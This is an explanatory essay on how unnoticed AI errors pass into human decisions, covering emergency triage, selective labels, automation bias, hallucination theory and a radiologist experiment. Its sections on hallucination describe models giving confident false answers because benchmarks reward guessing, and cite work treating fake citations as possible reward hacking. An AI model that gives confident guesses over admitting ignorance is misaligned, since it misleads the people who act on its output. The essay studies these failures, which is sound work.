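# Unnoticed AI Errors and the Human Decisions Based on Them

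## How an AI error passes into a human decision

An AI tool is software that gives a person the output of a model trained on data, to use in making a decision. Hospitals use such tools to estimate which patients will get worse, lenders to score applicants, employers to sort job applications, and office workers to summarise documents. A downstream decision is one based wholly or partly on the output. An error in the output is unnoticed if neither the tool nor the person flags it when the person decides, and it then becomes part of the decision.

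AI tools often help. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a Swedish trial in which breast screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard double reading. But according to the 2019 paper *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a system's mistakes when it has been generally reliable, when they are handling several tasks at once and when they are near the end of a shift.

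### An invented patient

Emergency departments sort arriving patients by urgency, a step called triage, and some now use a model to help. The European Union's AI Act lists emergency triage systems among its high-risk uses. Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026) describe one such tool in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, a study of the tool's finances in three American emergency departments. The software takes in the patient's age and sex, how they arrived, their vital signs, their main complaint and their known medical problems. It then estimates the probability of critical care (intensive care or death in hospital), emergency surgery and admission to hospital, and uses these to recommend a level from 1, the most urgent, to 5. Patients with a high enough probability of critical care or emergency surgery get level 1 or 2, and the rest get level 3, 4 or 5 depending on their probability of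 admission. Within seconds the nurse sees the recommended level with a short written explanation, and may choose a different level.

Staff use a patient's triage level to decide how soon and where to treat them. They see the most urgent patients at once and commonly send those at levels 4 and 5 to a fast track for minor complaints.

Suppose a hospital runs a similar tool, and a 67-year-old woman walks in feeling tired and sick. She has diabetes and heart failure, but another hospital holds her records, so her list of medical problems is empty. The nurse finds her pulse, temperature, blood pressure and oxygen level close to normal. The nurse then enters a breathing rate of 16 breaths a minute, the usual figure for an adult at rest, without counting. The woman is taking 26 breaths a minute, because she has pneumonia and the infection is spreading to her blood.

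The model computes a 1% probability of critical care from the data it has and recommends level 4. With the true breathing rate and a full medical history, it would have computed 9% and recommended level 2. The explanation on the screen lists normal vital signs, no known conditions, and arrival on foot. Six people are waiting, and the nurse accepts the recommended level. The woman joins the fast-track list behind a patient with a sprained ankle and another with a sore throat. When a doctor calls her two hours later, her blood pressure has collapsed, and she goes to intensive care.

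Someone could have seen the error at several points along this path.

- **Data entry.** The nurse could have counted the breaths, and the software could have recorded the medical history as unknown instead of as none. Bad input is a familiar complaint: "There's a lot of garbage when it comes to vital signs", an emergency physician told the interviewers for *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a 2026 study of acute care.
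- **Computation.** Few patients of 67 have no medical history at all, so the model had probably learned from few records like hers. A check for unusual input could have raised a flag. Without one, as *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* warns, a normally reliable system may go on to a confident and wrong prediction of low risk.
- **Reading the output.** This was the best chance. The nurse had the woman in front of her, breathing fast, and one question about her health would have contradicted "no known conditions".
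- **The fast track.** The doctor could have looked over the waiting patients before calling them in order, but the list showed only a name, a complaint and the number 4.
- **Afterwards.** The hospital could have compared the level with what happened to her.

If a model puts a patient's risk of needing critical care at 1% and she then collapses, her collapse does not prove that the estimate was wrong. Even if the model is working perfectly, about one in a hundred such patients will need critical care. To check the estimate, the hospital would have to gather several hundred patients whom the model had put at about 1% and count how many needed critical care. As Sánchez points out, clinicians see a tool's alerts one patient at a time and cannot judge its accuracy across a population.

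### Three ways an error stays unnoticed

The nurse let the error pass because a wrong level 4 looks like a right one. If the software had crashed or displayed a level 9, she would have known something had failed. But she sees a level 4 with a sensible explanation dozens of times a day, and it is nearly always correct. A summary that leaves out the one clause that mattered also looks like a correct one, and so does a wrong diagnosis suggested in good medical prose. Sánchez thinks it plausible that fluent language makes people more likely to accept wrong output, because it can convey more confidence than the content warrants, but found no study that had tested this directly.

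The doctor on the fast track missed the error for another reason. Nothing on the waiting list marked the 4 as a model's output, so the doctor could reasonably take it for the nurse's judgement. Software hides the origin of an output in this way whenever it writes the output into a form, ranking or summary that people already use. Designers often want this integration because it saves users from switching between screens. *Application of deep learning in prognostic prediction of non-small cell lung cancer*, for example, advises developers to integrate predictions closely into the health record so that they appear at the point of care. Hospitals have started to adopt risk scores inside their record systems, according to *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, which puts one supplier, Epic Systems, at 41% of the American hospital market. Neither article measured how many readers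 of an embedded score fail to realise that a model produced it, and the number surely varies with the design of the screen.

In many other settings, nobody observes the outcome that would expose the error. A company never learns how well a rejected applicant would have done the job, and a judge never learns whether a defendant kept in jail would have come back for his court date. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone gets to see.

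A lender that follows a tool's advice can misjudge the tool's accuracy because it never learns which rejected applicants would have repaid. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 applicants, and the lender approves 600 and rejects 400 on its advice. Of the 600 borrowers, 570 repay and 30 default. Of the 400 rejected applicants, 300 would have defaulted and 100 would have repaid. The tool is right about 870 of the 1,000 applicants, or 87%, but the lender sees only the 600 loans, where the tool is right 95% of the time. More data of the same kind would not help, because the lender would still not know which rejected applicants would have repaid. With other numbers, the visible figure could be too low instead. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research which found that tests on approved applicants systematically misstate how accurate and how fair a credit algorithm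 is for all applicants.

In medicine, this problem is called verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to work from 1983. Only patients whom a doctor already suspects of having a disease get the definitive test for it, so a tool's accuracy is measured on an unrepresentative group. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists further examples from child welfare, hiring, student placement, policing, financial auditing and content moderation.

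Hospitals can also lose track of patients after triage, although the risk seems lower because the patients are still in the building. If the woman had grown tired of waiting and gone home, the hospital would have recorded a low-urgency patient who left. Levin and colleagues excluded 3,925 visits, 2.2% of their total, because the patient left before staff had decided on discharge or admission. That exclusion is defensible in a study of revenue and waiting times, but it would remove some of the most important cases from a study of missed emergencies.

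The difference between these mechanisms matters in practice. With a label reading "generated by AI", the fast-track doctor would have known where the 4 came from, but the label would not have helped the rejected borrower.

### Terms for the errors and for the people who check

The study of how people handle wrong machine advice began in aviation research in the 1990s, when cockpit computers already did much of the navigating and fault detection. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) were among those who described what they called automation bias, in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, written at NASA's Ames Research Center. *Automation*, Skitka's later report to the same centre, described the worry that aids meant to reduce human error might create new kinds of error. Early experiments with students doing simulated flight tasks confirmed this.

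Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated output too much weight relative to other available information. The triage nurse shows it if she notices the woman panting but leaves the level at 4 because the screen shows a 4. The term has much the same meaning when applied to current AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes people who rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them.

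A person can act on an unnoticed error without being biased, that is, without giving the AI's output "more weight than it deserves." The fast-track doctor had twenty names and twenty numbers to go on. If the numbers are usually right and there is no time to examine everyone, working down the list in order is sensible, even though it will occasionally harm someone. Counting every accepted error in a study as a sign of bias therefore blames people for some errors they had no fair chance of catching.

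A commission error occurs when someone does something wrong because a tool advised it. For example, a doctor might prescribe a blood thinner because a machine misread the patient's heart tracing as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted such false readings in a quarter of cases and patients received unnecessary drugs in 10% of cases.

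An omission error is failing to act because the tool gave no warning. For example, a doctor might overlook a dangerous combination of drugs because the prescribing software did not show its usual alert. The 2017 experiment *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found that participants made both omission errors and commission errors, which are errors of acting on a tool's incorrect advice.

Commission and omission errors are easy to tell apart when a tool either raises an alarm or doesn't. They are harder to tell apart when the tool ranks patients, because every patient gets a number. Sending the woman to the fast track was a commission error, because the tool recommended it. Not calling a doctor to her at once looks more like an omission error, because the tool never showed a level 2. Since both errors came from the same wrong output, researchers studying ranking tools have to decide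 in advance how to count such a case.

A reviewer's job is to check an AI tool's output before it takes effect. For instance, *GPT-4o–Powered Preanesthetic AI* (2026) describes a system in which an anaesthetist must verify and sign the model's notes on a patient before they enter the medical record. The signature shows that someone approved the notes, but not how carefully they read them, and the paper acknowledges that a clinician's acceptance does not guarantee correctness. In triage, the nurse both reviews the output and makes the decision, with perhaps a minute to do both.

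A reference answer is the answer that researchers treat as correct when they measure the accuracy of a tool or person. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* (2026) used the physician's triage level as the reference answer. Nurses matched it for 53.1% of the children, the chatbot ChatGPT 4o for 76.1% and another chatbot, Grok 3, for 47.0%. These percentages measure agreement with a physician, so the study counted a chatbot as correct when it made the same mistake as the physician and a nurse as wrong when she spotted something the physician had missed.

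How a study defines an error can affect its result as much as the choice of reference answer. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a 2026 systematic review, found that the tools rated patients as less urgent than they were in 2% to 17.2% of cases. The reviewers suggest that the 2% figure may reflect a stricter definition, which counted only cases with potential for harm. None of the reviewed studies reported a serious adverse event attributable to the tools.

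### Three questions for the evidence

Whether unnoticed AI errors deserve special concern depends on whether they are harder to see than other software errors, whether people fail to catch them, and whether the companies that make or use AI tools have reason to understate them.

Each question needs its own kind of evidence. To compare AI with other software, researchers need to analyze how engineers specify and test each, and measure the tools in use. A count of missed AI errors alone provides no comparison. To learn whether people let errors through, researchers need experiments in which they plant the errors themselves and so know which outputs were wrong. Errors in such experiments tend to be more frequent and less harmful than errors at work, so researchers also need case reports and field data, although case reports cover only errors that someone found. Experiments and field data don't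 reveal a company's motives. Evidence of those comes from economic reasoning about who bears the losses from an error, and from company and court records of what firms knew and what they published. Bengio and colleagues observe that AI developers keep much of what they learn from internal tests to themselves, sometimes for legitimate reasons such as protecting intellectual property, and that much of the harm falls on other people. Developers therefore have an opportunity and a motive to understate errors, but only the records can show whether a particular company did so.

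## How AI errors differ from ordinary software errors

People have learned from decades of software failures that bugs can do serious harm and that programmers can usually find and fix them. They apply the second lesson to AI, where it often fails. They expect that someone specified in advance what the program must do, that a wrong output comes from a mistake in the code, and that a mistake stays fixed once it is repaired. These expectations are reasonable for a payroll program but hold only partly for a trained model.

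### A written rule and a trained model

Suppose the hospital with the triage tool had used a hand-written rule instead of the model. The rule is meant to give level 2 to anyone who takes 25 or more breaths a minute, and then check pulse, oxygen and other measurements, but the programmer types 35 by mistake. A tester enters a patient with 26 breaths a minute, gets level 4, finds the 35 in the code and changes it to 25. The change affects only patients who take between 25 and 34 breaths a minute.

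The tester knew that level 4 was wrong because the hospital had a specification, a statement of what the program must output for each input. The hospital has no specification for the model. If the staff could write down the right level for every combination of age, vital signs, complaint and history, they would not need a model, and even twenty yes-or-no facts about a patient make more than a million combinations. Instead, the developers test the model by counting how often its estimates fit records of past patients that they kept out of the training. This measures how accurate the model is on average, but not whether 1% was right for the woman with pneumonia.

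Some of these specifications would be very hard to write. *Omission and commission errors underlying AI failures* (Chanda and Banerjee, 2022) describes a traffic camera system in eastern China that ticketed a driver for holding a phone when he was only scratching his face. The mistake is obvious to anyone who looks at the photograph, but nobody can specify, pixel by pixel, how a hand holding a phone differs from a hand on a cheek.

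The lack of a specification comes more from the task than from the technology. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a language model (a model trained to predict text), how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, when the correct answer is 1. This question has an exact specification, and one line of ordinary code could catch the error every time. Developers can also write partial specifications for a model, for example that it must never rate a patient as less urgent when her oxygen falls. And plenty of ordinary software has a vague specification or none.

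The model also has no single wrong number like the mistyped 35. Its output depends on numbers called weights, which training adjusts to fit all the records at once. DeepSeek-V3 has about 600 billion of them, and an engineer could read every one without finding the cause of the miscounted Ds. Sometimes the cause lies in the training data. *Architectures of Error* (Chacón Sartori, 2025) describes a hypothetical script that prepares training files and replaces every "cout", a printing command in the language C++, with "print", which belongs to Python. A model trained on those files would write faulty C++. Developers could find and correct the faulty line in the script, but the model would stay the same until they trained it again.

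Researchers can often explain an error in general terms. Kalai and colleagues attribute the miscounting of letters in DEEPSEEK to the way language models split text into chunks, here D, EEP, SEE and K, instead of working with single letters. The remedy in this case was to use a different model, DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its working before it answers. It spells the word letter by letter and counts correctly.

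Retraining is a less precise repair than changing a 35 to a 25, because it changes weights that affect every patient's score. If the old model rates 9,000 of 10,000 test patients correctly and the retrained one 9,200, retraining may have corrected 500 cases and spoiled 300, but the average shows only the net gain of 200. Updates to ordinary software break things too, which is why programmers keep their old test cases and rerun them after each change. Model developers can do the same, but a model that passes on the saved cases may still fail on very similar ones.

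In another of Chanda and Banerjee's cases, a mother registered her face on an iPhone X indoors at night, and the phone also unlocked for her ten-year-old son. When she registered her face in different light, it no longer unlocked for him. An added question mark or a missing capital letter can change a language model's answer. The hand-written triage rule also has abrupt changes, since one extra breath a minute moves a patient from level 4 to level 2, but anyone who reads the rule can see where the jump is.

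The written rule does not reliably produce an error message either. If the nurse enters 16 breaths for a woman who is taking 26, the corrected rule returns level 4 with no warning, just as the model did. Software displays a message when a programmer foresaw the problem, such as a blank field or a letter typed in place of a number. Otherwise it can fail for years without warning, as the British Post Office's Horizon accounting software did when it showed branch managers shortfalls that did not exist.

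The model's wrong level 4 looked right because training makes a model's outputs resemble good ones, whether or not they are correct. Most readers would still catch some errors. In February 2025, according to *New sources of inaccuracy?*, a commentary on AI and misinformation, Google's AI Overview, which summarises search results, cited an April Fool's article about "microscopic bees powering computers" as fact.

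### Repeatable answers can be wrong

AI can be deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output, so the common account that this separates ordinary software from AI is wrong. The weights stay fixed after training, and a simple risk model like the one at the triage desk would return the same wrong figure of 1% for the woman's data every time the nurse ran it.

A language model's answers to the same question usually vary between runs, mostly because of random sampling. The model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and software picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token, which should make the answers identical.

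In practice, answers still differ, and *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains why. Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it returns 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts the two large numbers first, it returns 0.1. Answers vary mainly because servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the computer carries out the arithmetic for each request. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny numerical difference can decide between them and may change everything after that token, so a user's answer can depend on how busy the server is. Many engineers blamed parallel processors that finish their sums in an unpredictable order, but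 the paper points out that most single operations in a language model give exactly the same result when repeated.

Engineers can remove this variation by making each calculation independent of the batch size. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a summary by Morph, which sells code-editing models, reports that 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different outputs before this fix and all matched after it. The reported overhead was about 34%.

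Repeatability is useful because it lets an investigator reproduce the output that misled someone and lets a developer tell whether a change to the model or chance altered an answer. But it does not make errors predictable. The hospital has to run a repeatable model to find out what level it will assign a new patient, and even then the hospital does not know the correct level.

Repeatability can even hide an error. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. A user who asked three times would see that the model was guessing. With the random variation in its answers switched off, the model would have given the same wrong date each time, and the user might well have believed it.

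### Why language models produce false statements

The birthday is what researchers call a hallucination, a plausible but false statement from a language model. Kalai and colleagues offer the best-known explanation, which has two parts because developers train these models in two stages. In pretraining, developers fit the model to a huge body of text, and in post-training, they adjust it to be more useful and accurate.

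The first part of the explanation links making statements to judging them. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements from the training text and half are false ones, drawn evenly from all the plausible falsehoods. Any language model can take this test. Count a statement as "judged valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that

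error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here the error rate is the share of the model's output that is false, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model assigns to the statements it classifies as valid and those statements' share of the training text. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if δ were large, scaling those probabilities up or down would make the model fit the text better.

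For example, an unknown person's birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and a model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365. That is below the threshold of 1/364, so under this test the model classifies every date as invalid, including the right one. The right date makes up half the test, so the misclassification rate is 50%. No date passes the threshold, so δ is zero. The formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and a model that picks dates at random is indeed wrong 364 times in 365.

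False statements share half of the test, so each makes up only 1/(2|E|) of it. But the model classifies a false statement as valid only if it would output that statement with a probability above 1/|E|, which is at least twice as much, and this is where the 2 in the formula comes from. The proof handles valid statements that the model wrongly rejects, as in the birthday example, separately and gets the same factor.

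A model that cannot tell true statements from false ones will produce false ones, even if its training text contained no errors. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern a model could learn. Kalai and colleagues show that for such facts, under simplified assumptions, the error rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong. It should do much better on the capitals of countries, which appear many times.

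These results hold for a calibrated model at the end of pretraining. They do not make hallucination inevitable. The paper's counterexample is a program that looks up a fixed list of questions, does sums with a calculator and otherwise answers "I don't know". Rarity doesn't explain every hallucination. Models are notorious for inventing book and article references, even though these tend to appear in many places online. The *Nature* version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), suggests that a neural network may be a poor way to store such references.

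### How right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but developers choose between models by their scores on standard tests, called benchmarks, and most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. On these tests, "I don't know" always earns nothing, while a guess with a 1% chance of being right earns 0.01 points on average. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

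They propose telling the model that a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points, for some stated confidence level t. If the model has a probability p of being right, an answer earns on average

p − (1−p) × t/(1−t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, a slip that the *Nature* version corrects.) An answer with an 80% chance of being right then earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. Declining to answer earns zero, so it beats the second and loses to the first.

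Results from two OpenAI models show how much the scoring matters. *Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025), a plain-language account of the research, reports how both models did on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The score columns below give their scores per 100 questions under different penalties.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
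|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24 | −51 | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 22 | −4 | −56 |

o4-mini scores two points higher on accuracy but gives nearly three times as many wrong answers, 75 versus 26. Deducting more than about 0.04 points per error would reverse the ranking. For someone who will act on the answer, the difference in errors matters far more than the two points.

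Nobody had told these two models about a penalty for errors, so the table can't show how they would have responded to one. The 2026 paper tested this with four leading models of late 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5). It also tried a safeguard in which the model answers twice, compares the two answers and declines to reply if they disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard cut errors but lowered accuracy, from 49% to 42% for GPT-5, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would drop it. When the question included a scoring rule equivalent to losing one point per error, the safeguard raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30.

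However, telling a model the stakes did not by itself make it cautious. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so each would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question. Kalai and colleagues also concede that real users rarely say how confident they want a model to be.

### Replies and later results

The theorem follows from its assumptions, but some of them are questionable. It grew out of a 2024 framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper on the same framework, points out that a "fact" there is whatever the source of the training documents can contain. A model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating if it produced a true statement that Wikipedia lacks. The 2025 version allows any definition of error, but it still assumes that the training text is free of errors. Kalai and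 colleagues expect models trained on real, error-ridden text to make more errors, which seems right.

A sharper criticism is that the theory gives two causes of false answers without measuring either. A model may lack the fact, or training may have rewarded it for answering anyway. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes this criticism and sets up an experiment to separate the two causes. The experiment compares questions about real but obscure works with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to retrieve an answer in both cases, but an honest reply would be different in each.

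Human ratings can reward guessing too. Developers often use people's ratings of answers in post-training, and raters tend to prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). If so, changing how benchmarks are scored would leave part of the incentive in place. OpenAI's release of gpt-5-thinking-mini also suggests that benchmarks don't constrain developers very tightly, since the model declined half the questions on SimpleQA and lost two points of accuracy as a result. The 2025 paper that puts much of the blame on the field's benchmarks had four authors, three of whom worked at OpenAI. That explanation is convenient for a developer, but it may still be largely correct.

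Other researchers hold that no fix can be complete. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which presents a questionnaire for rating how reliable language models seem to users, cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a model can decline to answer. The two positions are more compatible than they seem, because a model that declines most questions avoids false statements but still doesn't match the truth on the inputs it declines. A refusal is better than a false statement for people who rely on the output, because they can see that the model hasn't answered.

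### How AI mistakes differ from human ones

Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* that reviewers' experience of checking other people's work can mislead them when they check a machine's. People tend to err at the edge of what they know, and their mistakes cluster, so someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong too. They make more mistakes when tired or distracted, and they often say when a subject is beyond them. Schneier and Sanders argue that language models make mistakes at seemingly random points across all subjects, and that their wrong answers sound as confident as their right ones. A reviewer who checks a few answers, finds them good and trusts the rest is assuming that errors cluster, which may not be true of a language model.

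AI errors are probably less random than they seem to users. If Kalai and colleagues are right, the errors cluster around details that are rare in the training text, but users can't see how often a fact appeared there. A lawyer may receive a correct summary of a famous judgment and an invented quotation from an obscure one in the same paragraph, with nothing in the style to distinguish them.

The claim about confidence also needs a qualification, because *The System Hallucination Scale* cites evidence that larger models carry usable signals of their own uncertainty, at least on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. A model's internal probabilities may show uncertainty that the wording of its answer does not, and a better design could show some of it to the user.

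Schneier and Sanders also list ways in which AI and human mistakes are alike. Small changes of wording alter a model's answers, just as they alter people's answers to opinion polls. Some models retrieve facts from the beginning and end of a long document better than from the middle, which resembles human distraction. The essay also recommends asking a model the same question many times in slightly different words and combining the replies, which few human colleagues would put up with. This check can expose a guess like the birthday, but it will miss an error that the model repeats under every wording, and a second model may share that error.

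### The Pentium division bug

Comparing AI errors with faults in conventional computing is a harder test of whether they are new than comparing them with human mistakes. In 1994 users learned that Intel's Pentium processor got some divisions wrong because a few entries were missing from a table its circuits used to look up intermediate values. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 should give 1.33382, but the chip returned 1.33374. It gave this plausible answer every time, with no error message.

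The bug therefore had several features that people think of as peculiar to AI. It gave no warning, and it depended on small details of the input, since divisions with nearly the same numbers came out right. The same division gave the same wrong answer every time, but this consistency didn't alert anyone to the error.

*An AI Odyssey, Part 1*, an essay on the reliability of AI systems, observes that the ways the Pentium could fail were "precisely definable", whereas errors in AI models are much harder to bound. Division has a complete specification, so anyone could prove an answer wrong by multiplying back. Once someone noticed the fault, engineers could use the missing entries in the chip's lookup table to work out which divisors were at risk, and programmers wrote patches that recognised those divisors and avoided the fault. The essay also mentions formal verification, which uses mathematical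 proof to show that a chip or program has specified properties, and so works only where someone can state those properties.

Most differences between AI errors and ordinary software errors are differences of degree. Conventional programs also fail silently, react to tiny changes in input and break after updates, but trained models do so more often, and their failures are harder to trace. Variation between runs is an even smaller difference, because engineers can remove it.

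AI errors differ in kind from ordinary software errors because nobody can determine the full extent of a model's errors on the tasks for which people most want it. No specification defines which outputs are wrong, and no missing table entry shows which other inputs will fail. This is true of triage, but not of counting letters or other tasks where a simple program can check the answer. A bank that had used a faulty Pentium could rerun its old calculations on another chip and correct every figure that changed. If the hospital reruns its model on last year's patients, it gets the same triage levels back, so it has to look into what happened to the patients to find the wrong levels.

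## Models of how people weigh AI advice

Nobody can look up whether the triage tool's level 4 rating is right, so the nurse has to weigh it against what she can see for herself. She may give it too much or too little weight, misjudge how much it adds to what she already knows, or not look at the patient closely enough to form her own judgment. Researchers have modelled these mistakes separately, and their models make different predictions about when an AI error will affect the decision.

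### Combining one's own judgement with a prediction

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) models a radiologist who reads a chest X-ray and sees an AI tool's probability that the patient has a certain condition. It compares the radiologist with someone who follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

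Bayes' rule is simplest in odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The updated odds are the original odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the new evidence is among people with the condition than among people without it. Suppose the radiologist's own reading gives 20%, and the AI's prediction is nine times as common among patients with the condition as among those without it, even after allowing for what the radiologist already knows. The odds become 9 × 0.25 = 2.25, a probability of 69%.

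Real people may depart from the rule, so the model adds two weights, b and d. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. Without its subscripts for the individual patient and radiologist, the formula is

log [p(ω=1 | sᴬ, sᴴ) / p(ω=0 | sᴬ, sᴴ)] = b × log [π(sᴬ | ω=1, s̃) / π(sᴬ | ω=0, s̃)] + d × log [π(ω=1 | sᴴ) / π(ω=0 | sᴴ)]

Here ω is 1 if the patient has the condition and 0 if not, sᴬ is the AI's prediction, and sᴴ is everything else the radiologist knows about the case. The letter p stands for the radiologist's beliefs and π for the correct probabilities. The symbol s̃ is whatever part of sᴴ the radiologist takes into account when judging how much the prediction adds. Someone who follows Bayes' rule has b = d = 1 and s̃ = sᴴ.

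Automation bias means that b is greater than d, and automation neglect means that b is less than d. With d = 1 and b = 0.5, the likelihood ratio of 9 counts only as its square root, 3, and the radiologist ends up at 43% instead of 69%. With d still at 1 and b = 1.5, the ratio counts as 27, and the radiologist ends up at 87%. A radiologist who halves both weights has neither bias, because the definitions compare the two weights.

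In an earlier version of the same paper, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) prove that automation neglect alone cannot make advice harmful, as long as people weigh their own information correctly (d = 1). Such people move in the right direction but not far enough, so whenever the prediction changes their decision, Bayes' rule would have changed it too. People with automation bias can overshoot, so advice can leave them worse off. If these were the only mistakes, a hospital with sceptical staff would get less from its tool than it could, but the tool would not make their decisions worse.

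### Counting the same evidence twice

The proof assumes that people know how much of the AI's information they already have. A radiologist and an AI tool looking at the same X-ray will often react to the same features. Agarwal and colleagues call it signal dependence neglect when the radiologist treats the two readings as independent evidence. In the formula, s̃ is empty when this happens.

In a made-up example, 100 of 700 patients have a condition. A faint shadow appears on the X-rays of 80 of those 100 patients and of 120 of the 600 healthy ones, so it is four times as common among the sick. Of the 200 patients with a shadow, 80 are sick, or 40%. If missing a sick patient and treating a healthy one are equally bad, the radiologist should treat only patients whose chance of being sick is above 50%. The radiologist therefore treats none of the 200, which is the wrong decision for the 80 who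 are sick.

Now the hospital adds an AI tool that flags every X-ray with the shadow and no others, so the flag adds no information. A radiologist who takes it for independent evidence multiplies the odds by 4 again, or by 2 if she gives it only half the weight it would deserve if it were independent. With half weight, her odds go from 2/3 to 4/3, a probability of 57%, and she treats all 200 patients. She is now wrong about 120 of them instead of 80, even though she underweighted the advice.

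### The radiologist experiment

To find out which of these mistakes radiologists make, Agarwal and colleagues had 227 of them read X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford's hospitals. The radiologists saw the X-ray in one of four conditions: alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), or with both. The AI tool, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and did not use the clinical history. The main analysis covers two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

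Most of the radiologists (159) each read 60 patients' cases, 15 in each condition, and never saw a patient twice. Another 33, from a Vietnamese hospital group, each read 60 patients' cases in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. The remaining 35 each read 50 patients' cases without AI and then again with it. These repeat readings show how the same radiologist assessed the same patient with and without the AI prediction.

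Five chest specialists at another hospital provided the reference answer after seeing the X-ray and the history. A patient counted as having a condition if the specialists' average estimate of its probability was above 50%. Accuracy therefore means agreement with these specialists. The main results held when the researchers built the reference answer in other ways.

The researchers measured accuracy by how often the AI or a radiologist would rank a patient who has the condition above one who doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5. The AI scored 0.85, which was better than 78% of the radiologists. The best statistical combination of AI and radiologist scored 0.88, so combining the two could improve on the AI alone.

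On average, AI assistance made no significant difference to the radiologists' accuracy, while the clinical history brought their probabilities 4% closer to the reference answer. The radiologists did take the AI into account, since seeing its predictions cut the gap between their probabilities and the AI's by 18.3%.

The average combines gains and losses. Radiologists did better with the AI when it was confident that a condition was absent (a probability below 20%) and worse when its probability was in the middle of the range. Few patients had predictions above 80%, so the experiment provides little evidence about how those affect radiologists. Radiologists who had been unsure also did better with the predictions, while those who had been confident that nothing was there did worse.

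Double counting can produce those losses, but automation neglect alone cannot. In the November 2025 revision of the earlier version, Agarwal and colleagues estimated b at 0.26 and d at 0.87, and the data best fit a model in which radiologists ignored the overlap between the AI's information and their own. If an AI prediction is nine times as common among sick patients as among healthy ones, a radiologist who gives it a weight of 0.26 treats it as if it were 1.8 times as common. Agarwal and colleagues again found both mistakes in the 2026 version, which uses a different statistical method.

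The earlier version also sorts the repeat readings by what this model predicts. The last column shows how much the distance between the radiologist's probability and the reference answer (on a scale from 0 to 1) changed when the AI's prediction was on the screen.

| Predicted effect of AI assistance | Share of readings | Observed change in error |
|---|---|---|
| Helps | 24.7% | −0.111 |
| Could help or harm | 53.8% | +0.033 |
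| Harms | 21.5% | +0.043 |

The average hardly changed because, weighted by the share of readings, the gain in the top row and the combined losses in the other two rows were both 0.027.

The finding of no average gain is better supported than this explanation of it, because the researchers preregistered the experiment but not the procedure for estimating the weights. The radiologists also knew they were reading old cases, although they were about as accurate as the colleagues who originally diagnosed the same patients.

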